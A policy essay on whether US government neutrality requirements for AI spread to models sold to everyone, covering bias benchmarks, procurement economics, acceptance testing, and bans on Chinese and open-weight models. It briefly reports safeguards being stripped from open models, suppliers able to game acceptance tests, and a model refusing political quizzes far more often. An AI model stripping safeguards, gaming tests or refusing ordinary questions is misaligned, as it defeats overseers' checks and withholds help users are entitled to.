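In the 1990s, the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules in California spread to other US states. Manufacturers had to meet California's standards to sell there, and many found it cheaper to make one product for the whole country than to make two. This became known as the California effect. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how European Union rules spread worldwide in the same way.

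*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives five conditions for one jurisdiction's rule to become the default in other markets. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the ability to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. The people or companies it regulates must be unable to escape the rule by moving elsewhere. Making separate versions for different markets must also be impossible or too costly, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

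The first four conditions make companies follow the rule only inside the EU, and the last determines whether they also follow it elsewhere. Estée Lauder uses a single safety standard for 95% of its production because separate formulas would cost more than they save. Film distributors, by contrast, sell DVDs with different region codes, and carmakers fit different emissions technology for different countries. Sometimes the law rules out a separate version. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, although US authorities had cleared it.

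### Why a neutrality requirement spreads less easily

The EU can shut a company out of a market of 500 million consumers, while a federal agency can only withhold its own purchases, so a developer that refuses the agency's terms can still sell to any bank or school in the country. For Anthropic, the Pentagon's own purchases were a small part of the revenue it expected to lose from the government's wider measures. Enforcement is also fairly weak. GSA can run its own bias tests, but its clause now requires only reasonable efforts from contractors.

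Bradford's argument also depends on the strictest rule becoming the default. A face cream that meets the EU's limit on a chemical also meets every looser limit. Political neutrality has no strictest version in this sense. The executive order lists systemic racism among its examples of ideological bias, and another government might object to a model that avoided the subject. Making the model stricter would not satisfy both. Safety refusals fit the theory better, because a model that refuses enough for the most cautious buyer also refuses enough for the others, though it refuses too much for buyers who want fewer refusals.

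Open-weight models make it easier for customers to escape one buyer's requirement, which weakens a condition for that requirement becoming the market default. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applied Bradford's theory to the EU's planned AI law, predicted that customers outside the EU would be more sensitive to changes in price and quality because they could choose products that did not comply. Similarly, a bank that dislikes the government's idea of neutrality can download a model whose developer never agreed to it. The more customers can do this, the more business a developer risks losing by giving everyone the government's version.

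The cost of a separate version depends on how early in production the developer has to split it from the main version. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* calls this point the fork. An early fork, such as using different training data, may mean training two models, while a late fork can be as simple as changing a setting. Tesla, for example, limited its Autopilot in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

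A developer can usually meet one buyer's neutrality requirement by making a separate version late in development. It can write a different system prompt or, if that isn't enough, tune a copy of the model on about a thousand prompts, as Phan and colleagues did with Qwen. A requirement to keep hazardous biology out of the training data has to be met earlier. OpenAI would have had to repeat most of the base training to make a second version of its larger gpt-oss model with different data. Requirements of that kind are therefore more likely to affect the version everybody gets.

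Companies sometimes apply a rule everywhere even when they could easily limit it to the places that require it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2019 study which found that 58% of popular websites gave Americans two rights from EU privacy law, to delete their data and to take it elsewhere, although websites can check where a visitor is. Extending an existing feature costs little, and keeping two standards can bad publicity, as when critics attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. A developer that sold the government a balanced assistant and the public a slanted one could expect similar complaints.

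### Government and military editions

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers special editions of closed models, including ChatGPT Mil and Gemini for Government. According to Vincent, its versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini have all cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorization for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with more features due later. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it went through months of security testing before launch.

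These differences in security and features don't show that the underlying model answers political questions differently or refuses less. With Claude, the differences extended to behavior. Anthropic allowed military customers some uses that it denied to commercial ones, and in 2025 it introduced Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies that refuses less often when handling classified material. Neither change applied to customers using the ordinary Claude, such as hospitals.

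Security rules make this kind of separation more likely. If a developer already has to run a separate service to protect government data, giving that service its own system prompt costs almost nothing extra. In the bargaining example, the developer changed everyone's version only when creating a separate version had a substantial fixed cost. For the Pentagon's editions, the developer has already paid most of that cost for reasons unrelated to behavior. A civilian agency that uses an ordinary business subscription is more likely to share a version with other customers.

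### Did general-release models change after the order?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published political-bias tests within four months of the order. OpenAI's test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, and checked for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side.

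The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier ones. The absolute change is small, because the earlier models' worst scores were only 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3). Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the balance of the models' answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models from several developers on 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally good. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama's score is the least certain. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, it changed the most when GPT-5 did the grading instead, partly because GPT-5 accepted some neutral-sounding answers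 that hadn't done what the user asked.

The connection between the order and Anthropic's post looks weaker on a longer timeline than the dates around the post suggest. Fortune (2025) presented the post in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI", and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that OMB's guidance to agencies was due a week later.

| Date | Event |
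|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic begins training Claude on traits that include political even-handedness |
| February 2025 | Anthropic begins reporting political-bias results for new models |
| July 15, 2025 | OpenAI announces that it is developing new bias tests |
| July 23, 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14319 |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| October 9, 2025 | OpenAI publishes its test and results |
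| November 13, 2025 | Anthropic publishes its comparison of six models |
| December 11, 2025 | OMB issues its guidance |

OpenAI's July 15 announcement, *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), also mentions several months of feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum, so the order did not start this work. The order came only 15 days before GPT-5's release, too late to have shaped most of that model's training.

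An early start doesn't rule out political pressure, because conservatives had complained about slanted chatbots long before the order and companies could have anticipated it. But developers also had a commercial reason to act. In May 2025, Harrison (2025) reported on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. A prompt could make many models more neutral, and users trusted the result more. If ordinary customers want neutrality too, a developer might have made the same changes without a government requirement.

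A better test of spillover is whether the chatbots' answers changed. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes after the order and compared the results with a 2024 study. It found no meaningful move to the right among the mainstream chatbots except Grok. Grok's shift probably had little to do with federal contracts. In July 2025, Elon Musk publicly objected to one of its answers and the next day released a new version that answered differently.

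But Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, refused to answer the quizzes far more often than the previous version did. The refusals would suit a government that doesn't want models to volunteer partisan judgments. They also fit Anthropic's list of traits for Claude, which predates the order and includes not giving opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control.

Later tests had results similar to the Brookings one. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven leaned left, with scores between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much that this average was not statistically different from zero.

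*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) tested six models for The Washington Post in June 2026 with more than two dozen political questions. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. All three developers now supply GenAI.mil, so selling to the government has not made their general-release models alike. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after the deadline for agencies to give staff a way to report slanted answers.

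Schaul limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides of an argument, although Gemini usually managed to give both. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce the results. He also used the models through their APIs with his own system prompt, so any instructions about balance that OpenAI gives ChatGPT would not have applied. If a developer relies on its system prompt to make a model neutral, business customers who write their own prompts don't get that neutrality. Anthropic tells such customers that they don't have to follow its standards on even-handedness.

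Anthropic's test allows a rough comparison over time. GPT-5 scored 89% on it in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 90% when Phan and colleagues ran it in 2026. Google's score was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two groups may have used different settings, so Google's drop may not be real. But neither company's score rose much after OMB issued its guidance.

A flat trend doesn't quite prove the order had no effect. *POW* (2025) found that newer models from most developers leaned further left than older ones, though they would also express a wider range of views. If that drift would otherwise have continued, the order might have stopped it. But Alibaba's Qwen 3 was less liberal than earlier Qwen models, even though Alibaba released it before the order and had little prospect of federal contracts. Models can evidently move in either direction for other reasons. To isolate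 the order's effect, researchers would have to run the same test on models released before and after it, and compare developers that sell to federal agencies with those that don't.

The evidence so far suggests that the order changed general-release models slightly, if at all. It could still have changed the government editions, which none of these tests covered. Developers also had a political reason to limit any changes to those editions, because visibly changing a public model to suit the White House would have drawn criticism from Democrats. On the day of the order, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the administration's action was "patently unconstitutional" and its view of chatbots baseless (Markey, 2025).

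### What lower prices do to a requirement

Commoditization could change these incentives. Suppose two developers sell models that customers consider equally good. If one charges less, customers move to it, and the other has to cut its price to win them back. The cuts stop near the cost of running the model, because below that the seller loses money on every request. They don't stop at a price that recovers the cost of training, since the developers have already spent that money. An open-weight model makes this worse for developers, because a host can sell access to it without having paid for the training.

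Prices haven't fallen that far. In August 2026, customers on Vercel's gateway still paid about eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones, presumably because they thought the closed models were better for some work. But where models are close substitutes, companies have less profit to spend on compliance. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* cites an investors' estimate, made before ChatGPT, that AI companies kept 50% to 60% of revenue as profit. If costs rose by 10%, those companies would still keep 45% to 56%, while a company that had kept only 10% would be left with 1%. (The paper says AI companies would keep 40% to 50%, but that would require a larger rise in costs.)

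In this example with invented numbers, a developer sells 1,000 units of use to ordinary customers and 100 to a large government customer. Each unit costs the developer 4 to run. Meeting the government's requirement costs 150 for tuning and testing. The developer can then either change everyone's version, which drives away some ordinary customers, or spend another 100 to run a separate version for the government.

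| | Market price 10, 5% of customers would leave | Market price 5, 5% would leave | Market price 5, 20% would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the government at the market price | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit lost if everyone's version changes | 300 | 50 | 200 |
| Extra cost of a separate version | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheaper way to comply | Separate version | Change everyone's version | Separate version |
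| Total cost of complying | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| Lowest government price at which the developer complies | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

At a market price of 10, the government's business easily covers the developer's cost of complying with the requirement. If the price falls to 5, it no longer does, and the developer turns the government down unless the government pays 20% to 30% more than everyone else.

The effect reverses if the government pays more than the market price. Suppose it pays 8 per unit, which earns the developer 400 before compliance costs, and the next model will cost 1,200 to train. When the market price is 10, the developer makes a profit of 6,000 from ordinary customers and can refuse the government's terms. When the price is 5, it makes only 1,000 from them, which is 200 short of the training cost. With 5% of customers ready to leave, the government contract adds exactly 200 after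 compliance costs, so the developer has a strong reason to accept terms it would have refused at the higher price.

Which effect is larger depends mainly on what the government pays. GSA has been negotiating discounts, including one in its 2026 agreement with OpenAI, so the loss of margin is probably the larger effect for civilian agencies now. A discounted contract can still help a developer by bringing in new users or a reputation for security, benefits that the example leaves out.

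Lower prices have a mixed effect on spillover too. In the middle column, the developer changes everyone's version because each customer brings in so little profit that losing a few costs it little. But customers who see the models as interchangeable leave more readily, and in the last column this makes a separate version the cheaper option again. Cheap models are therefore most likely to spread the government's requirement when other customers like it or don't notice it.

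### Models that companies give away

Some companies publish models because they profit from something else. In 2002, the programmer and writer Joel Spolsky explained this strategy, often called "commoditize your complement". Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and gasoline. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a company gains when competition lowers the price of what its customers need alongside its own product.

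AI models and chips are complements, so Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, has an obvious interest in cheap models. It also publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. AsiaAI.FYI's *Enterprise AI* (2026) describes these models, along with a $7 billion investment in the model developer Poolside, as a way to keep customers on Nvidia's hardware. It reports that customers other than the largest cloud companies spend over $40 billion a quarter with Nvidia's data center business, and that many want to run models locally. AsiaAI.FYI is an AI-drafted summary of Taiwanese reporting, so it is weak evidence of Nvidia's motives.

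A publisher like this has little to gain from meeting a buyer's behavioral requirement. If an agency downloads Nemotron and runs it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia has already made its money from the chips, whether or not the model's answers are balanced. The agency could switch to another company's chips, but it would have to care a great deal about neutrality to do that over a slanted answer its own engineers could correct.

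Nvidia's objection to GSA's draft flowdown duties showed that it cares about rules that would stop people from using open models at all. It would probably also meet a requirement that cost little and made its models more popular, such as one for better documentation. The strategy therefore makes a publisher indifferent, rather than hostile, to many of a buyer's terms.

### Compliance as a selling point

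Commoditization might also strengthen buyers' requirements. If two models are equally capable and cost about the same, a seller needs another way to stand out, and a credible promise about how its model will behave could be one.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* explains why a buyer's requirement might need outside help to become the market default. Buyers can't judge some qualities of a product even after using it. A company that buys hiring software, for example, may never learn whether it discriminates. Sellers then compete on what buyers can see, such as price, and careful sellers may leave the market because nobody pays them for the extra care. A trusted certificate can fix this, as the EU's CE safety mark does for some products even in Australia and New Zealand. Buyers have the same problem judging political neutrality, since a bank sees a model's individual answers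 but not the pattern across thousands of them.

Sellers already compete on assurances about security and privacy, which developers of closed models include with their services. These assurances matter more in some regions than others. In Mozilla's survey, 39% of developers in South Asia named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, compared with 18% in Greater China. But compliance doesn't seem to make developers give up on open models, so it may not decide many purchases.

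Developers also seem to be competing on neutrality. Anthropic named its rivals in its comparison and published the prompts and grading instructions, so other developers can check the scores or try to beat them. Brookings noted that OpenAI, by contrast, had provided no way to reproduce its test, and found no shared standard across the industry.

So far this competition looks weak. Schaul cites a survey of 10,000 Americans who preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. Yet of the six models he tested, only Gemini gave both sides almost every time. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the survey, said he would have expected the others to have caught up. GPT-5.5's poor results in June also didn't stop GSA from signing its agreement with OpenAI in September, while the agency was writing a neutrality clause.

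Security differs from neutrality because buyers make it a condition of sale. Developers spent months getting their models through the Pentagon's security review because they couldn't offer them on GenAI.mil until they passed. No agency has made a published neutrality score a condition in the same way, so a developer can't count on a better score to win a contract.

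## Testing, hosting and origin rules in place of a developer's promise

An agency can test a model against its own pass mark for neutrality, even if no developer has promised to reach it. It can also set terms for the company that runs the model and rule out models from certain countries, but only testing measures the model's answers directly. Governments could go further and restrict open-weight models for everyone, an option US officials discussed in the summer of 2026.

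### Testing the system that users get

Acceptance testing means checking a product against an agreed standard before paying for it or putting it into use. The agency should test the assistant in the form its users will get, with the compressed weights, system prompt, filters and reference material in place. A test of the full-precision download would have missed the refusals that returned in Perplexity's compressed R1 1776.

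Suppose the agency will accept slanted answers to at most 1% of questions. It asks 1,000 questions and finds 10 slanted answers, so the assistant barely passes. But a different 1,000 questions might have produced 6 slanted answers, or 15. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The method used to calculate this range captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the public asks a million questions a year, the range is equivalent to about 5,000 to 18,000 slanted answers.

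To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the agency would have to reject any assistant with more than 4 slanted answers. That cutoff protects the agency but also excludes many good assistants.

| True rate of slanted answers | Chance of passing if the limit is 10 | Chance of passing if the limit is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 44% |
| 1% | 58% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 12% | Under 1% |
| 2% | 1% | Under 1% |

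A larger test reduces both kinds of mistake. With 10,000 questions and a limit of 83 failures, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would almost always pass, while one at 1% would pass less than 5% of the time. Using an AI judge makes it affordable to grade 10,000 answers, but a judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 200 adds about 5 false failures per 1,000 answers, which is half of the original allowance.

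These figures apply only if the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. If 50 of the 1,000 questions are in Chinese and the assistant answers all 50 well, its true failure rate in Chinese could still be almost 6%. If none are in Chinese, the agency learns nothing about those answers. If 2% of the public write in Chinese and get a slanted answer half the time, those answers alone would account for the whole 1%.

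Similar questions also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the agency asked about 100 topics in ten wordings each, and all 10 failures came from a single topic. If wording makes no difference, the result is equivalent to one failure in 100, and the interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. A random sample also doesn't cover people who try to provoke a bad answer, because they keep searching until they find a wording that works.

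The agency has to repeat the test whenever someone changes the weights, their compression, the prompt, the filters or the reference material. It needs new questions each time, or the supplier can tune the assistant to the old ones. It should also limit retries. An assistant with a true rate of 1.5% has a 12% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 46% chance of passing at least once if the supplier can submit it unchanged five times.

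If a contractor supplied the assistant, the agency can withhold payment until it passes, and GSA's clause already gives the government a right to test. If the agency downloaded the model itself, the pass mark binds only its own managers, who can lower it when a deadline approaches. Congress has started to require this kind of testing in national security. The defense act for fiscal 2026 calls for a Pentagon framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that the act also calls for testing standards for publicly available models in classified intelligence systems.

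### What a host can promise

Companies that sell access to other developers' models are reluctant to promise anything about the models' answers. According to Will, Palantir told GSA that making a platform responsible for every aspect of a third party's deployed model would be "contrary to established procurement law." The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that contractors can neither stop commercial providers from having people review content nor make them disclose a model's intermediate steps.

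Both were trying to weaken a government rule, so their comments may understate what terms they would accept for a good price. The coalition's points also apply more to closed models than to open ones. A host that runs gpt-oss on its own servers decides whether its staff read the conversations, and it can record everything the model produces, including its reasoning. It can't vouch for how OpenAI trained the model, but it can make narrower promises about its own service.

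| Promise from the host | How the agency could check it | How the host could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agreed version at an agreed precision | Compare its answers with those of the agency's own copy | Serve a compressed copy at busy times |
| Give notice before changing prompts or filters | Ask the same set of questions every week | Make changes too small for the set to reveal |
| Keep slanted answers below 1% | Run acceptance tests with new questions | Tune the model for the topics in earlier tests |

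A government can also impose duties on hosts by law. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let US companies keep hosting Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government could then have held the hosts responsible, even though the Chinese developers had no obligation to it. The proposed order was about security, but a similar one could cover how a model answers. Hosts might respond by dropping the models, since few companies would accept unlimited liability for a low-margin service.

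Terms that bind commercial hosts don't apply to a company that runs a model for itself. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customized Qwen models on US servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one Qwen model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

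Customers and business partners of Airbnb and DoorDash could ask for promises about the finished service. When a model is used only internally, such as by an analyst running Qwen on a laptop, there is no outside party to ask for them. That leaves the analyst's employer as the only one to set a rule and check that it is followed.

### Rules about where a model comes from

A model's country of origin is only a rough guide to its behavior. CAISI found that a Chinese model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points much more often in Chinese than in English, but a ban on Chinese models treats both uses alike. Such a ban also does nothing about slant in an American model. Its advantage is that a small office without engineers can apply it, provided the office knows which model it is buying.

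The main federal ban is Section 1532 of the 2026 defense act, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. It gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the company behind it. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from any in which it holds at least a 20% stake. The Pentagon must also consider guidance against other developers based in or influenced by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

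Contractors may not use the banned models to perform a Pentagon contract, but they can still use them for other customers. The defense secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations or "mission critical functions", which could allow many exceptions. The law firm Freshfields compares the ban to the one on Huawei telecommunications equipment in the 2019 defense act. It says contractors need to investigate an AI model's origins and ownership, which is harder than checking the brand of a router.

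Section 1532 doesn't mention derivatives. It covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek, so if DeepSeek re-tuned a copy of Llama, the result would be banned even though Meta did the base training. R1 1776, Perplexity's re-tuned version of DeepSeek's R1, is less clear. A contractor could argue that Perplexity developed it, and the Pentagon could answer that Perplexity only adjusted DeepSeek's work. The Pentagon's reading seems better to me in ordinary language, since most of what the model can do came from DeepSeek.

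 A cautious contractor would avoid the model either way, because replacing it later could take months.

Newer proposals deal with derivatives directly.

| Rule | Status | Models covered | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, 2026 defense act | Law | DeepSeek, High Flyer and related companies | Not mentioned |
| Section 1651, Senate's 2027 defense bill | Proposal as of mid-October 2026 | Ten named Chinese companies and others associated with China | Banned if "substantially derived" from a restricted model |
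| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced October 1, 2026 | Developers that count as "foreign entities of concern" | Agencies couldn't buy software that relies on a restricted model |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes both proposals. The Senate's list includes Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai as well as DeepSeek, so it would cover the base models behind most new derivatives. The Senate's definition of a derivative includes models made by re-tuning, merging, compression or distillation (training one model on another's answers). By mid-October the full House had passed its own defense bill, while the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). MeriTalk reported that an earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025, would have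 let agencies use such models only with approval from Congress and OMB.

Under the Senate's definition, the Pentagon probably couldn't use Cursor's Composer 2, because it was built from Kimi's weights. The model that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's answers would probably be banned too, although CTGT found that it hadn't inherited DeepSeek's censorship. The rule would therefore exclude a model because of its origin even after tests had found its behavior acceptable. That makes sense if Congress is worried about flaws that tests miss, but much less sense if it is worried about slanted answers.

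Enforcing origin rules depends on suppliers disclosing a model's origin or revealing it by accident. A developer discovered Composer 2's base model from an identifier Cursor had left in its service. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warns that people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. An agency that has a model's weights can compare them with those of a suspected parent, but this isn't possible with only hosted access. Distillation is even harder to prove because the new model has its own weights.

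The administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that three people described the plan to Reuters as a way to discourage the practice without banning it. Disclosure may not deter every company, since the heads of Coinbase and the startup Lindy have publicly promoted their use of Chinese models to cut costs, according to a news item on Slashdot. But it would help any buyer with its own origin rule. For example, a Composer 2 customer would have learned about Kimi from Cursor.

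### The 2026 debate over restricting open weights

Some officials wanted to go beyond government purchasing. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would have stopped US companies from using their models without a license. Officials raised the idea again in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese open-weight developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's models.

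On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter defending open weights. James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the original signers sold access to a leading closed model. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic didn't. The number of signers had passed 230 by August, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models lower costs and let customers adapt a model without becoming locked in to one provider. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse." It asks for more computing power for startups and researchers. It also favors legal action against unlawful copying of closed models over broad limits on distillation. Many signers had money at stake.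 Nvidia sells chips, Fireworks AI and Together AI host open models, and DoorDash runs Chinese open models.

In early August the White House excluded open models from its new system for reviewing advanced AI before release. Developers voluntarily submit closed models for a 30-day government review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House didn't publish the rules or explain the exclusion. Tech Brew suggested that a review would achieve little if anyone could download a model afterwards and remove its safeguards. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might add open models later.

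The exclusion helps open developers but could also hurt them. Some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, according to Fortune (2026). A bank could easily mistake a security review for a broader endorsement, even though passing it doesn't show how a model answers questions about loans or politics.

By October the administration had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, but in November the two House committees warned about dependence on Chinese models and called for American alternatives. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance (BSA) urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that many industries benefit from the lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

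### The case for limits and the case against

The best argument for limits concerns dangerous abilities. The House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open model for a few thousand dollars of computing, and that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. If that is right, a buyer that insists on strict refusals protects only its own users. The committees also doubt that the models will stay cheap and available. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, so a company in that position could lose much of its bargaining power with the next release.

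The best argument against a ban is that it would restrict legitimate users rather than attackers. In a post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" and that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. His admission is more credible because he runs one of those companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya agrees that sophisticated attackers would still get advanced capabilities. Former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Axios that researchers would lose models they can study and modify freely (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

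Milder limits can also favor large developers. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, has warned that heavier scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

### Leverage for buyers or pricing power for developers

For most buyers, limits on open models would raise prices without strengthening their requirements. In the bargaining example, removing the open model raises the price under an equal split from 25.5 to 65, and the contract includes the neutrality clause in both cases. With a fixed list price of 30, the agency pays the same after the open model is removed but loses the clause, because the developer can then refuse it without risking the sale.

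A ban on Chinese models alone would hurt the agency less, because it could still use gpt-oss, Nemotron or Beam, a 501-billion-weight model that Reflection released in October. If the best permitted model were worth 50 to the agency instead of 80, the price would rise from 25.5 to 40.5 under an equal split, or from 41 to 65 under the outside-option rule.

Limits on open models could help a buyer whose requirement drives away the developer's other customers. In the earlier example, the developer refused the agency's clause because those customers could switch to open models. If they couldn't switch, the developer would change the version everyone uses to meet the clause. But the agency would then pay 65 and keep 55, whereas with open models available it would pay 10.5 for a model without the clause and keep 89.5.

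A government might accept that loss if it wanted to change the whole market, for example by making every widely used model refuse to help with cyberattacks. It would have to act before a model's release, because a later ban wouldn't delete the copies people already have. Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The requirement would apply to American developers that publish their weights even if no agency bought from them. It would also add to the cost of an open release, though he would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

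Chinese developers could ignore an American testing rule, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since it has its own reasons to fear them. China has no similar reason to help an American agency get politically neutral answers.
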